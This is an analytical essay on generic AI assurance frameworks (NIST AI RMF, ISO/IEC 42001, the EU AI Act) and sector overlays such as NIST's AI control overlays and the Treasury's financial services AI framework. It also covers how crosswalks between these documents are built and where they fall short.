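# Generic AI assurance frameworks and sector-specific overlays: what the overlays add, where they conflict, and what can be assured about a general-purpose model

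## What AI assurance frameworks ask for, and why sectors add their own rules

AI assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated requirements. Generic frameworks set such requirements for AI in any use. The best known are the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the rules for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Hospitals, carmakers, banks and armed forces must also follow their own sectors' rules, some of them decades older than the generic frameworks. A set of sector rules used together with a generic framework is called an *overlay*. In its narrower, strict sense, the term means a full set of controls, or safeguards, made by tailoring a generic starting set.

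Suppose a hospital, a carmaker, a bank and a defence ministry buy the same large language model. The developer gives each of them the same certificate from an outside auditor, confirming that the developer's management of AI conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. The hospital plans to use the model to triage patients by urgency, so it has to show how many urgent cases the model misses among patients like its own. The carmaker wants drivers to control parts of the car by voice, so it has to show, in the terms of its industry's functional safety standards, that a wrong output will not make the car behave dangerously. The bank will use the model to prepare and send payments, and examiners will want to know what happens when it sends a wrong one. The ministry has to show that its system stays dependable when an enemy tries to deceive it, that its use in war is lawful, and that it works with allies' systems.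 *A Maturing AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2025), a paper from the British technology trade body techUK, lists all three among the distinctive problems of defence.

The certificate settles none of this, though every word in it may be true.

### What the evidence is about

Assurance can concern an organisation, a model or a deployed system, and evidence about one of them supports few conclusions about the others. Evidence about an organisation covers how people run it, including who is responsible for the AI, whether staff assess risks before a release, and what they do after an incident. Evidence about a model comes from testing the trained model, for instance by counting its wrong answers to a fixed set of medical questions. A deployed system includes the model and the other software, data, users and procedures around it, so evidence about the system has to come from the setting where it will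 work, or a similar one.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026), a white paper from Sapienza University of Rome, gives the example of a model that predicts when equipment will fail. The prediction has little direct effect. The risk depends on how operators interpret it, how maintenance schedules change in response, and how false alarms affect staff trust. A well-run company can still release a poor model, and a good model can do harm in a badly designed workflow. A mediocre model may be acceptable where a competent person checks every output.

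### The generic texts and their force

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (version 1.0, January 2023) is voluntary and applies to organisations of any size in any sector. It divides the work into four functions. *Govern* covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities for AI risk at every stage. Staff can carry out the other three functions for one system at a time. *Map* means setting out the system's context and the risks that arise in it, *measure* means assessing and tracking those risks, and *manage* means deciding which of them to act on and how. In the hospital, staff would map the triage tool by writing down who uses it, on which patients, and what follows from a wrong answer. Then they would choose tests. NIST leaves the tolerance for risk to each organisation, so it does not specify what test result is good enough, and it issues no certificates of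 conformity with the framework.

Version 1.0 will soon change. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and in August 2026 NIST still described the revised version as in progress. An executive order of 29 September 2026 also directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". Existing legal definitions stay the same for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated the day after the order, still lists the framework under its AI name.

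ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes rather than how a product performs. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. Adoption is voluntary, but an organisation that adopts it can ask an outside body for a certificate. The standard requires top management to ensure that the organisation has an AI policy and AI objectives (ISO/IEC, 2023). The organisation must also assess and treat its AI risks, assess the effects of its AI systems on people and society, audit itself and correct any problems it finds.

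However, the organisation itself sets much of what it is assessed against. It chooses the objectives and the scope of the management system, which may cover only part of the company. An annex lists reference controls, but the organisation may leave some out if it gives its reasons in a document called the statement of applicability. Two developers with quite different safeguards can therefore both conform. ISO/IEC also note, in defining a control, that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume.

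Certification is a third-party assessment under the companion standard ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which sets requirements for the bodies that carry it out. ISO/IEC 42006 also covers the scope of a certificate, surveillance after the first audit, re-certification, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. A certificate means that a qualified outsider examined the developer's management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met ISO/IEC 42001. This is useful to the four buyers, none of whom could easily inspect the developer's risk process themselves. But the certificate does not attest to an error rate or to the safety of any application. SAI Assurance's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Information Technology Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* likewise presents the standard as a way to manage AI risk across an organisation, without examining the details of particular applications,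 even though the firm has a commercial interest in the standard.

In March 2026 CEN, one of the European standards organisations, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard without modification. This approval does not by itself tie the standard to the AI Act because, as Bisconti and Galisai explain, a European standard gets its legal effect from being cited in the EU's Official Journal. A supplier that follows a cited standard can claim a presumption of conformity with the corresponding legal requirements, so it does not have to defend its own method in detail.

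The AI Act itself is binding. Its high-risk requirements apply to systems in uses that the law singles out, such as safety components of certain regulated products and tools that assess people's creditworthiness. They attach to the system that a supplier puts on the market for a stated intended purpose. The supplier must:

- run a risk management process through the whole life of the system (Article 9);
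- govern the data for training, validation and testing (Article 10);
- draw up technical documentation and build in automatic logging (Articles 11 and 12);
- give the organisations that deploy the system usable instructions (Article 13);
- design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14);
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, which concerns the supplier as an organisation. A separate part of the Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the ministry's system may fall outside it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports the analyst Anton Leicht's view that the Act has faltered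 amid repeated delays to its implementation.

The three texts leave a gap around the model, which is the one thing all four buyers in the opening case share. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the developer's organisation, the high-risk articles cover the finished system and its supplier, and NIST's framework covers whatever system an organisation chooses to map.

### Why there are so few numbers

Article 15 is typical in making "appropriate" accuracy a legal duty without setting a figure. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds, but leaves the supplier to define them beforehand to suit the intended purpose. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a text covering every sector could hardly set the figures itself, because an AI model nearly always works inside a larger system of equipment, people and procedures, which determines the consequences of an error. How much error, delay or variation people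 can tolerate depends on the domain's risks, its regulation and what society expects of it. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports diagnosis. Likewise, logs that suffice for a shop's chatbot would not let investigators reconstruct a decision by a police system.

How often a medical tool's alarms are right depends on where it is used, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A triage tool might catch 95% of urgent cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clear 95% of the rest (its specificity). Among 10,000 patients of whom 1% are urgent, it flags 95 of the 100 urgent cases and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only about 16% of its alarms are right, and nurses would soon learn to ignore it. In a ward where 20% of 10,000 patients are urgent, it flags 1,900 of the 2,000 urgent cases and 400 of the 8,000 others, so about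 83% of its alarms are right.

As a remedy, Bisconti and Galisai propose dividing the work between layers. The generic standard defines families of tests, the processes a supplier must run and the form evidence must take. It contains no sector's thresholds, but it has places where a sector profile (an adaptation of the generic text to one field or use) can insert them. A generic robustness standard might define tests of how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and how it fails under stress. A clinical profile would require a minimum sensitivity and specificity for triage at stated ranges of prevalence, and confidence estimates that remain reliable across demographic groups. A rail profile could use the same tests with different limits, so laboratories would keep one set of tools and skills.

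The scheme puts the burden on those who assemble and judge the evidence. A supplier must show both that it followed the general methods and that it met the sector's targets. Assessors must understand both the methods and the targets. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a control may go unchecked if the sector authority and the digital technology authority each assume the other is checking it.

Even if every sector agreed on its tolerances, immature measurement methods would still be an obstacle. The same model can give different outputs to the same input, small shifts in the data can cut performance sharply, and models can score well on many benchmarks by relying on surface patterns. A threshold is little use if two laboratories cannot get the same result. The white paper therefore redefines reproducibility as the stability of a measured property under controlled variation, with confidence intervals,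 instead of identical outputs. Where nobody yet knows the right threshold, it suggests release in stages, with monitoring for early signs of harm.

The case for layers is based on engineering practice, and the white paper reports no trial of them. The argument seems right about ordinary errors, the kind that a hospital and a retailer weigh differently, but a sector is often too coarse a unit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI in November 2026. The OCC (2026) observes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The same bank could use both, so a single threshold for banking would fit neither. Bisconti and Galisai allow for profiles by application as well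 as by sector, and the banking example suggests that the application will usually matter more.

But some hazards hardly vary by sector. Schwab and colleagues point out that training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children, and that every system built on the model inherits its capabilities. No sector tolerates such imagery, so a generic framework could set a limit without waiting for sector rules.

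### New layers and old regimes

Sector layers of some kind have had official support for some time. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked the public about AI accountability in 2023 and received more than 1,400 responses. It found significant agreement on the need for sector-specific oversight, according to Nextgov's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* (2024). Sector layers come about in two quite different ways.

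Some sector overlays derive from a generic AI framework. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile of its framework, announced on its page *AI Risk Management Framework*. The profile will point operators to particular risk management practices. In Britain, techUK describes police forces, courts and emergency services adapting the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 to their needs. A derived overlay keeps the vocabulary and structure of the generic framework, so a reader can trace each sector requirement back to a generic one.

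Other sector regimes predate the generic AI frameworks. techUK says British financial firms build on long-standing model risk management practices and fiduciary duties, and extend existing validation methods to cover AI. Road vehicles had functional safety standards before any of the generic AI texts existed. Regimes like these have their own terms, evidence and often inspectors, and nobody designed them to fit a generic AI framework.

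The OCC's framework is only weeks old, but it belongs to the older banking regime. The OCC tells examiners to use it to supplement existing risk practices and not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework establishes no supervisory expectations for banks. The bank in the opening case would therefore make its argument about payments mostly in terms that its examiners already used for operational and compliance risk.

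In many countries, older institutions seem to do most of the governing of general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues mapped the relevant rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Four in five of the governing bodies they mapped have mandates older than general-purpose AI. Where duties apply, they fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms (hospitals and banks, for example), and seldom on the company that trained the model. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where most of the strongest models come from.

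This arrangement raises three questions. The first is what each sector's layer adds to the generic framework, and how people build such a layer or match it to another document. The second is which layer prevails when two conflict or cover the same product. The third is how much a developer can establish about a general-purpose model before anyone knows whether it will be used in a hospital ward, a car, a payment system or a command post.

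## How a generic set of controls is turned into an overlay

The method for making overlays comes from computer security and is older than the generic AI frameworks. NIST maintains a catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53. Its companion, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020), explains how to use the catalogue to build a set of controls for a particular system or class of systems. US federal agencies must implement a minimum set of the controls, and private organisations can choose to use the method.

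Each control is a short statement of what an organisation or system must do. Many controls have *enhancements*, which add to the basic control, and some contain blanks, called *parameters*, for the organisation to fill in. Few organisations want the whole catalogue, so NIST supplies starting sets called *baselines*: three for security (low, moderate and high) and one for privacy.

### One control, from baseline to guidance

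Suppose a company uses a predictive model to screen job applicants' CVs. One of the controls it has to consider is RA-5 (vulnerability monitoring and scanning), which calls for regular checks for security weaknesses.

The company first chooses a baseline by rating how much harm would follow if the system's information leaked (a loss of confidentiality), if someone altered it (integrity), or if people could not access it (availability). The highest of the three ratings determines the baseline, because a failure of one kind usually leads to the others. If leaked or altered applications would do moderate harm and an outage would do only a little, the company starts from the moderate baseline, which includes RA-5.

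Next it looks for *common controls*, which another department or an outside provider already runs for many systems. If the IT department scans every server, the CV tool can inherit those scans. The tool's owner still has to judge whether those scans protect it well enough.

The next step is *scoping*, in which the company removes the controls that do not apply and decides where the rest do. It keeps RA-5 for the machines and software that run the model. It removes a control on wireless networks if the tool uses none, and it might remove some backup measures that serve only availability, which the company rated low. The company may not drop a control that the law requires. For every other control it drops, it has to record a reason and get a responsible official's approval.

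Sometimes a system needs the protection a control provides but cannot use the control as written. For example, a full scan might slow the live tool so badly that recruiters cannot work. The company could instead scan an identical copy and monitor the live system more closely. NIST calls such a substitute a *compensating control*. The company must explain why it could not use the original control and how the substitute gives comparable protection, and accept any risk the substitute brings.

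RA-5 also has a blank for how often to scan. If the company writes "every month", that value becomes part of the control, and an assessor can fail the company for going longer than a month without a scan. Organisations may fill in the blanks before they choose compensating controls, because the chosen value may make the original control unworkable.

The company can also add controls. A scanner checks software for known flaws, so it would probably not detect that applicants can raise their scores by hiding text in their CVs. The company might therefore add SA-11(2), an enhancement outside the moderate baseline, which requires developers to analyse the system's weak points and the threats to it. Finally, the company writes guidance for its staff, for example that scans should cover machine-learning libraries as well as the operating system. Guidance may explain a control but not change its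 intent or original wording.

This work produces a set of controls for one system. An overlay is the result of doing it once for a whole class of systems, so that each owner does not have to start again. The overlay records which version of the catalogue was used, which systems it suits, and why particular controls were selected or rejected. It can also explain what to do when it conflicts with the baseline, or how to combine it with other overlays. An overlay may be a full set of controls, but NIST also accepts one that only adds a few controls to a baseline, or one that starts from no baseline.

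### NIST's overlays for AI

In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper for applying this method to AI, in a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), lists five proposed use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a large language model;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
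- using a single AI agent;
- using several AI agents that work together;
- security controls for AI developers.

These categories are defined by the type of AI and how people use it, not by sector. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* puts both CV review and credit underwriting under predictive AI, so an employer and a lender would use the same overlay. In the opening case, the hospital would probably start with the generative overlay for its triage assistant, and the bank with the single-agent overlay for its payments.

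The predictive overlay is the furthest along. NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of it in January, for discussion at a workshop. The drafters begin with NIST's own taxonomy of attacks on AI and match the attacks to controls that would counter them. They assume that the user has already implemented the moderate baseline, so the overlay contains only the controls that matter for the risks of predictive AI. The outline works through eleven controls, five from the moderate baseline and six from outside it, and proposes nearly fifty more. Five of the eleven show the kind of thing it adds:

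| Control | In the moderate baseline? | Draft guidance for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Yes | Consider separate identities for training pipelines, the running model and monitoring agents, and limit service accounts to particular data and computing resources |
| CM-4, impact analyses | Yes | Analyse changes to software and data pipelines for their effect on the model's behaviour, since even minor ones can alter it |
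| RA-5, vulnerability monitoring and scanning | Yes | Scan at deployment and after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and include machine-learning libraries |
| SA-15(1), quality metrics | No | Do not deploy a model until it meets the metrics that the organisation has defined |
| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | No | Test whether an attacker can plant data that helps to extract training data |

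None of the eleven entries changes what a control requires. Ten add only to the discussion that accompanies the control. For RA-5, the drafters also propose a value for the control's blank, but that value ends with scans at "organization-defined intervals", so the organisation still has to choose how often to run them.

So far, the overlay adds a selection of controls and an explanation of how they apply to AI. This is still useful, because an experienced security team will know the principle of least privilege but may not realize that a training pipeline needs its own identity.

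The overlays deal mostly with security, which NIST defines here as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. The guidance on CM-4 also mentions bias and accuracy, and the list of further candidates includes several privacy controls. But the overlays are designed around attacks, and many bad outcomes happen without an attacker. A company could implement every control in the table and still have a CV tool that rejects good applicants or treats women unfairly. Similarly, the hospital could learn how to protect its triage assistant from tampering without finding out how many urgent cases the assistant misses.

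The project is running late. NIST planned to publish drafts of an overview and the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026, but its project page, updated on 20 October 2026, still offered the January outline and listed no public draft. It planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. NIST also renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October, following the executive order on terminology. The overlays will be optional, and NIST suggests that organisations use as many or as few of their suggestions as they find useful.

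### A sector version of the AI framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists outcomes for an organisation to reach, and sectors adapt them in profiles. A profile for employment would address different risks from one for detecting credit risk and fraud, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2023) explains. The framework has no baselines or blanks to fill in, so organisations can't tailor it in quite the same way as a set of controls that has them.

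NIST's own sector profile, for critical infrastructure, had not reached a draft by May 2026. An unsigned online guide from that month, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists only the April concept note for it.

The financial industry has moved faster. On 19 February 2026 the US Treasury released the voluntary Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, developed it with more than 100 financial firms. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) is the fullest public account of how the framework works, although KPMG helped to write the framework and sells help in applying it.

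The framework keeps NIST's four functions and their categories and subcategories. It adds a layer of 230 *control objectives* under the subcategories. Each objective is a policy, process or operational step for reducing a stated risk. There are 81 under govern, 47 under map, 59 under measure and 43 under manage.

A firm does not have to take on all 230 at once. It first fills in a questionnaire about its use of AI, which places it in one of four adoption stages. Each stage keeps the objectives of the stage before and adds more. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the totals:

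| Stage | Typical use of AI | Objectives that apply | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | None in critical functions or business decisions | 21 | – |
| Minimal | Non-critical tasks, with no external-facing use and no sensitive data | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | Some influence on outcomes, but not on critical decisions | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | Autonomous decisions in critical functions, with sensitive data | 230 | 37 |

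The questionnaire covers six topics: business impact, governance, how the firm deploys AI, its use of third parties' AI, its goals, and the sensitivity of its data. The firm starts with the statements for the Embedded stage and works down, stopping at the first stage where any of the six statements fits. A single advanced use can therefore place the whole firm in the top stage. The bank in the opening case, whose model will send payments, would probably have to consider all 230 objectives even if it used AI for nothing else.

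Other cases are harder to place. FTI Consulting imagines a mid-sized bank with a customer chatbot and ChatGPT for all its staff. FTI thinks Evolving probably does not fit, but recommends choosing it anyway because one employee may be pasting customer data into ChatGPT. In KPMG's summary, however, AI at the Minimal stage is not external-facing, so the chatbot alone seems to rule that stage out. So whether 67 objectives apply depends on how the bank interprets a few sentences about itself.

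The bank also needs to know where it uses AI before it can answer the questionnaire. But as FTI points out, the framework is supposed to help the bank build an inventory of its AI systems.

### From a NIST outcome to evidence

The first subcategory under govern, GV-1.1, shows what the extra layer does. In it, NIST asks organisations to understand, manage and document the legal and regulatory requirements that involve AI. A bank could agree with this and still not know what to do in practice.

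Under objective GV-1.1.1, the bank should identify and monitor the laws, regulations, contracts and sector requirements that apply, and build them into its policies, procedures and operations for AI. As those requirements change, the bank should update its governance documents and check that it still complies. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) summarizes GV-1.1.3 as calling for procedures, including audits and impact assessments, to validate that AI systems comply with the law. GV-1.1.6, in the same subcategory, covers how long the bank keeps data and what happens to the data over its life.

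A separate reference guide suggests five example controls and four examples of effective evidence for each objective. For GV-1.1.1, the evidence would probably include something like a dated register of the applicable rules, with a named owner for each and a record of the resulting policy changes. For GV-1.1.3, it might be a completed impact assessment or an audit report. An examiner can ask to see any of these, whereas it is hard to inspect whether a rule is "understood". But KPMG warns that the guide's examples do not guarantee that a firm will satisfy its regulators or auditors.

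The framework creates no legal obligations, and the sixteen objectives that Illinois Lawyer Now and FTI Consulting describe vary in how much they add to NIST's outcomes. A few nearly repeat them. For instance, NIST already asks organisations to examine and document the privacy risks of an AI system, and MS-2.10.1 begins with much the same request. Most break a broad outcome into tasks that someone can assign and check, as GV-1.1.1 does. A smaller number specify a document or procedure that the corresponding NIST outcome does not, such as an acceptable use policy for AI (GV-1.2.3), service level agreements with AI vendors (GV-6.2.3) or a way of tracking people's consent to the use of their data (MS-2.10.3).

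Most of the added material, by volume, is examples. The reference guide gives five example controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, for a total of 1,150 controls and 920 pieces of evidence. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* quotes an industry council that took part in the work as calling the framework "an operationalization" of NIST's, which is an accurate description.

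None of the sixteen objectives sets an error rate, a time limit or any other figure that a system has to reach, so the bank still has to find its acceptance criteria elsewhere. Little in them is specific to finance, and a hospital or a retailer could adopt the acceptable use policy, the vendor agreements and the consent procedure almost unchanged. The other 214 objectives may be more specialised, and the framework does draw on financial sources, including bank supervisors' guidance on model risk. But under GV-1.1.1, the bank mostly has to find its sector's rules for itself.

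### Small firms and checklists

The added precision makes the framework more work to implement. FTI Consulting calls it "a heavy lift" and expects the work to involve legal, compliance, technology, vendor management and human resources staff, as well as the board. This is harder for a small credit union, where the same few people may do all of these jobs, than for a large bank with a department for each.

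Josh Magri, who heads the Cyber Risk Institute, which produced the framework, says in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* that it offers "practical, scalable guidance" for different stages of adoption and is essential for both community and multinational institutions. The law firm ZwillGen likewise sees the stages as a form of proportionality that lets smaller institutions concentrate on the controls that match their adoption stage and resources.

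This partly answers the objection, because a firm that barely uses AI faces 21 objectives, which seems manageable. But the stages measure how a firm uses AI, not how many people it employs. The biggest increase, 105 objectives, comes at the first step, when a firm moves from almost no AI to low-risk tasks. A small lender that buys a product that automates credit decisions could reach the top stage within weeks and face the same 230 objectives as a multinational. Its borrowers can suffer as much from a bad decision as any other lender's, so it would be wrong to excuse it from the substance of the objectives, though it may need other ways to meet them.

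SP 800-53B is better on this point. NIST acknowledges that its baselines assume an organisation has the staff and money to run them, and that towns, emergency services and small businesses may have neither. One option for them is to use compensating controls. For example, a small organisation that cannot divide a sensitive task between two people might instead audit more often, train the person who does it or vet them more thoroughly. The financial framework allows something similar, since KPMG advises firms to weigh the value of evidence against the cost of producing it, but SP 800-53B also requires the organisation to explain in writing why its substitute gives comparable protection.

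The other worry is that firms will tick off objectives without becoming any safer. The Global Treasurer's *The US Treasury's New AI Playbook* (2026) welcomes the change from "responsible AI" to auditable tasks, but predicts that the list of 230 points will become the de facto benchmark once examiners and internal auditors have it. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) also expects the framework to be used in examinations, audits and contract negotiations, even where no regulator adopts it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* rejects the word "checklist" in favour of "remediation blueprint". That fairly describes the intent, but examiners with many banks to cover may well use it as a checklist anyway.

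SP 800-53B contains a partial remedy for this too. NIST notes that assessors have traditionally passed or failed each control separately, although the failure of one control may not matter much to the organisation's overall protection. It suggests grouping controls by the *capability* they are meant to produce together, then judging whether the organisation has it. For the bank in the opening case, one such capability would be stopping a wrong payment before the money leaves. Several of the financial objectives are relevant to this, including those on human supervision of AI (GV-3.2.1), monitoring in production (MS-2.4.1) and incident response (MG-4.1.6). The bank could have good paperwork for all three and still not know whether they work together. To find out, it would have to feed some wrong payments into a test copy of the system and see how many get through.

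## How a crosswalk matches two documents, and what the match leaves out

Soon after a firm has worked through one framework, customers and regulators often ask about a second. The bank in the opening case might finish its 230 objectives under the financial services framework and then have to deal with ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI Act. A *crosswalk*, a table that matches the provisions of one document to those of another, lets the bank reuse some of its work. How much it can reuse depends on the kind of match the table records, and most published crosswalks for AI record very little.

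### Kinds of match

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, set out NIST's method for making crosswalks. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy documents but expect it to work for other kinds of information too. Before matching anything, the people making a crosswalk (the mappers) should write down who will use it and why, which provisions it compares, the direction of the mapping and how complete it will be, so that users don't have to guess what a match means. The mappers then choose a style of match.

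The simplest style is the *concept crosswalk*, which records only that two provisions are related. It takes little work to make and is enough to point readers to more material on a topic. But a reader who wants to know whether meeting one provision helps meet the other still has to read both.

A *supportive relationship* records how one provision helps to achieve another. The mapper can also specify whether the first is one possible way of achieving the second, a necessary part of it, or a prerequisite for it. Two provisions can instead be marked as identical in wording, equivalent in meaning, or contrary to each other.

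*Set relations* treat each provision as a set of elements. Provision A can be equal to B, a subset of B (B contains everything in A and more) or a superset of B. The two can also intersect (they share some content, but each has content the other lacks) or have no relationship. The relation depends on whether the mapper compares the provisions' wording, meaning or practical results, so the mapper has to record which. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical NIST provisions on managing identities and credentials, one for "users" and the other for "individuals". The provisions intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use those words for the same people.

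None of the five set relations marks a contradiction. Suppose one rule requires a bank to keep its logs for five years and another requires it to delete them after six months. Both rules concern log retention, so a mapper might well enter "intersects with", the same entry as for two compatible rules. This is a serious limitation for anyone combining a generic framework with a sector's own rules, because conflicts are one of the main things they need to find.

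Mappers also can't automatically convert "intersects with" into a supportive relation, as they can with the other overlapping relations (a subset, for instance, becomes a necessary part). "Intersects with" doesn't show which part of the two provisions overlaps, so an expert has to reread the pair.

### Coverage depends on direction

Here are three invented rules for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. The elements have the same numbers wherever they appear.

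| Element | A: generic AI standard | B: banking rule | C: consumer credit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep a list of all AI systems | Yes | | |
| 2. Name a person responsible for each | Yes | | |
| 3. Log every output | Yes | Yes | |
| 4. Test for errors before release | Yes | Yes | |
| 5. Have independent staff repeat the tests | | Yes | |
| 6. Test again every year | | Yes | |
| 7. Give applicants the reasons for a refusal | | Yes | Yes |
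| 8. Keep the logs for five years | | Yes | |
| 9. Let applicants ask for a human review | | | Yes |

A and B intersect because they share elements 3 and 4. A bank that complies with B has done two of A's four elements, or 50%, and a bank that complies with A has done two of B's six, or 33%. In general, the share of A that B covers is the number of elements they have in common divided by the number of elements in A. The overlap therefore has two values, one for each direction, and they can differ widely. If A contained only elements 3 and 4, it would be a subset of B, and complying with B would cover all of A, but complying with A would still cover only a third of B.

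These percentages also count every element equally. Naming a responsible person might take an afternoon, while having independent staff repeat the tests could take months, so a bank that has covered 33% of B may have done much less than a third of the work.

A intersects with B, and B intersects with C in element 7, but A and C have nothing in common. Scarfone and colleagues give a similar warning about supportive relationships, since A may support B in a different way than B supports C. Subsets are safer to chain. If A is a subset of B, and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C, provided the mappers compared the same thing both times.

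### The published crosswalks from NIST's framework

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists tables that match its AI Risk Management Framework to other texts. NIST made some of them and outside organisations supplied the rest. NIST lists a crosswalk only if it accurately reflects the contents of NIST's framework, but sets no such condition for the other document. NIST also warns that a listing does not mean that it endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other.

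Microsoft supplied the *NIST AI RMF to ISO/IEC FDIS 42001 AI Management system Crosswalk*, which matches NIST's subcategories to clauses from the final draft of the ISO standard. It is a concept crosswalk, with no column for how two items are related or why they were matched. Each of NIST's 72 subcategories has at least one match, and all 38 of the ISO standard's reference controls appear in the table. A reader could easily conclude that the two documents cover each other almost completely.

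Some of the matches are weak. Under Govern 1.7, an organisation should have procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely", but the only match is the ISO clause "AI system operation and monitoring", which, judging by its title, is about systems that are still running. Under Measure 2.6, the organisation should demonstrate before deployment that a system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. One of the four matches is the recording of event logs, which can help people investigate a failure but can't show in advance that a system is safe. Measure 2.7 concerns security and resilience, but none of its seven matches has "security" in its title. The crosswalk also contains clerical errors. For example, clause B.2.2 has the title "AI policy" in some rows and "Customers" in another.

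Even a good match may not tell a buyer much about a certified company. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that the clauses starting with B come from Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing the controls in Annex A. The company may have left out some of those controls, so a hospital that used the crosswalk to translate its supplier's ISO certificate into NIST's terms would also have to check the supplier's statement of applicability.

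A better crosswalk is Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which uses set relations to match ISO/IEC 42001 to another catalogue of controls and marks some parts of the standard as having no relationship to the catalogue. INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025) is even coarser than Microsoft's table. It matches whole functions, so everything under the Govern function shares a single list of clauses from the ISO guidance on AI risk.

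The other well-known crosswalk is to AI Verify, a testing framework and toolkit from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Companies use AI Verify to assess their own systems through technical tests and checks on their processes. In the joint crosswalk, NIST (2023) and IMDA list AI Verify process numbers for each of the 19 categories in NIST's framework, again without saying how the processes relate to the categories. The list for Govern 3, on diversity and inclusion in the workforce, includes entries on reproducibility and robustness.

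The crosswalk leaves out AI Verify's technical tests, which are the part of AI Verify that produces measurements. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), says this is because NIST's framework has no testing toolkit to match them to. This is logical, but the tests can still be useful for NIST's outcomes. For example, FPF suggests using AI Verify's fairness tests for Measure 2.11, under which organisations evaluate fairness and bias.

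Joining the two tables to make a crosswalk from AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001 can match unrelated topics. NIST and IMDA match Govern 3 to AI Verify's processes for robustness, meaning that a system keeps working when it receives unexpected input. Microsoft matches part of Govern 3 to the ISO guidance on human resources. The joined table would therefore match robustness to human resources.

A later crosswalk by IMDA (2025) is more detailed, and matches individual actions in NIST's profile for generative AI to individual AI Verify processes. It still doesn't specify what kind of relation each match represents. For example, it matches nineteen actions to one process, Accountability 9.10.1, and a user can't tell whether that process fully achieves any of them.

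A company can use the 2023 crosswalk between the Singaporean and US frameworks to find related material, but the crosswalk does not commit either government to accept evidence prepared for the other's framework. *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), therefore seems to go too far in saying that the crosswalk achieved "interoperability" between the two.

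### Differences behind the matches

Even with better labels, a crosswalk can match two provisions that use similar words but apply to different things. Dhiman argues that crosswalks between ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the AI Act hide differences in legal force, in what each document governs, and in what each means by risk.

A bank that uses credit scoring may have a certified process for checking the quality of its data, but Article 10 of the AI Act applies to the data behind a particular scoring system, so the bank needs a record for that system as well. The Act also lists credit scoring as high-risk, but the bank might assess the same system with NIST's framework and find that little risk remains. Dhiman recommends recording both results, since the legal duty applies even when the assessment is favourable, and the legal category doesn't measure the system's actual risk.

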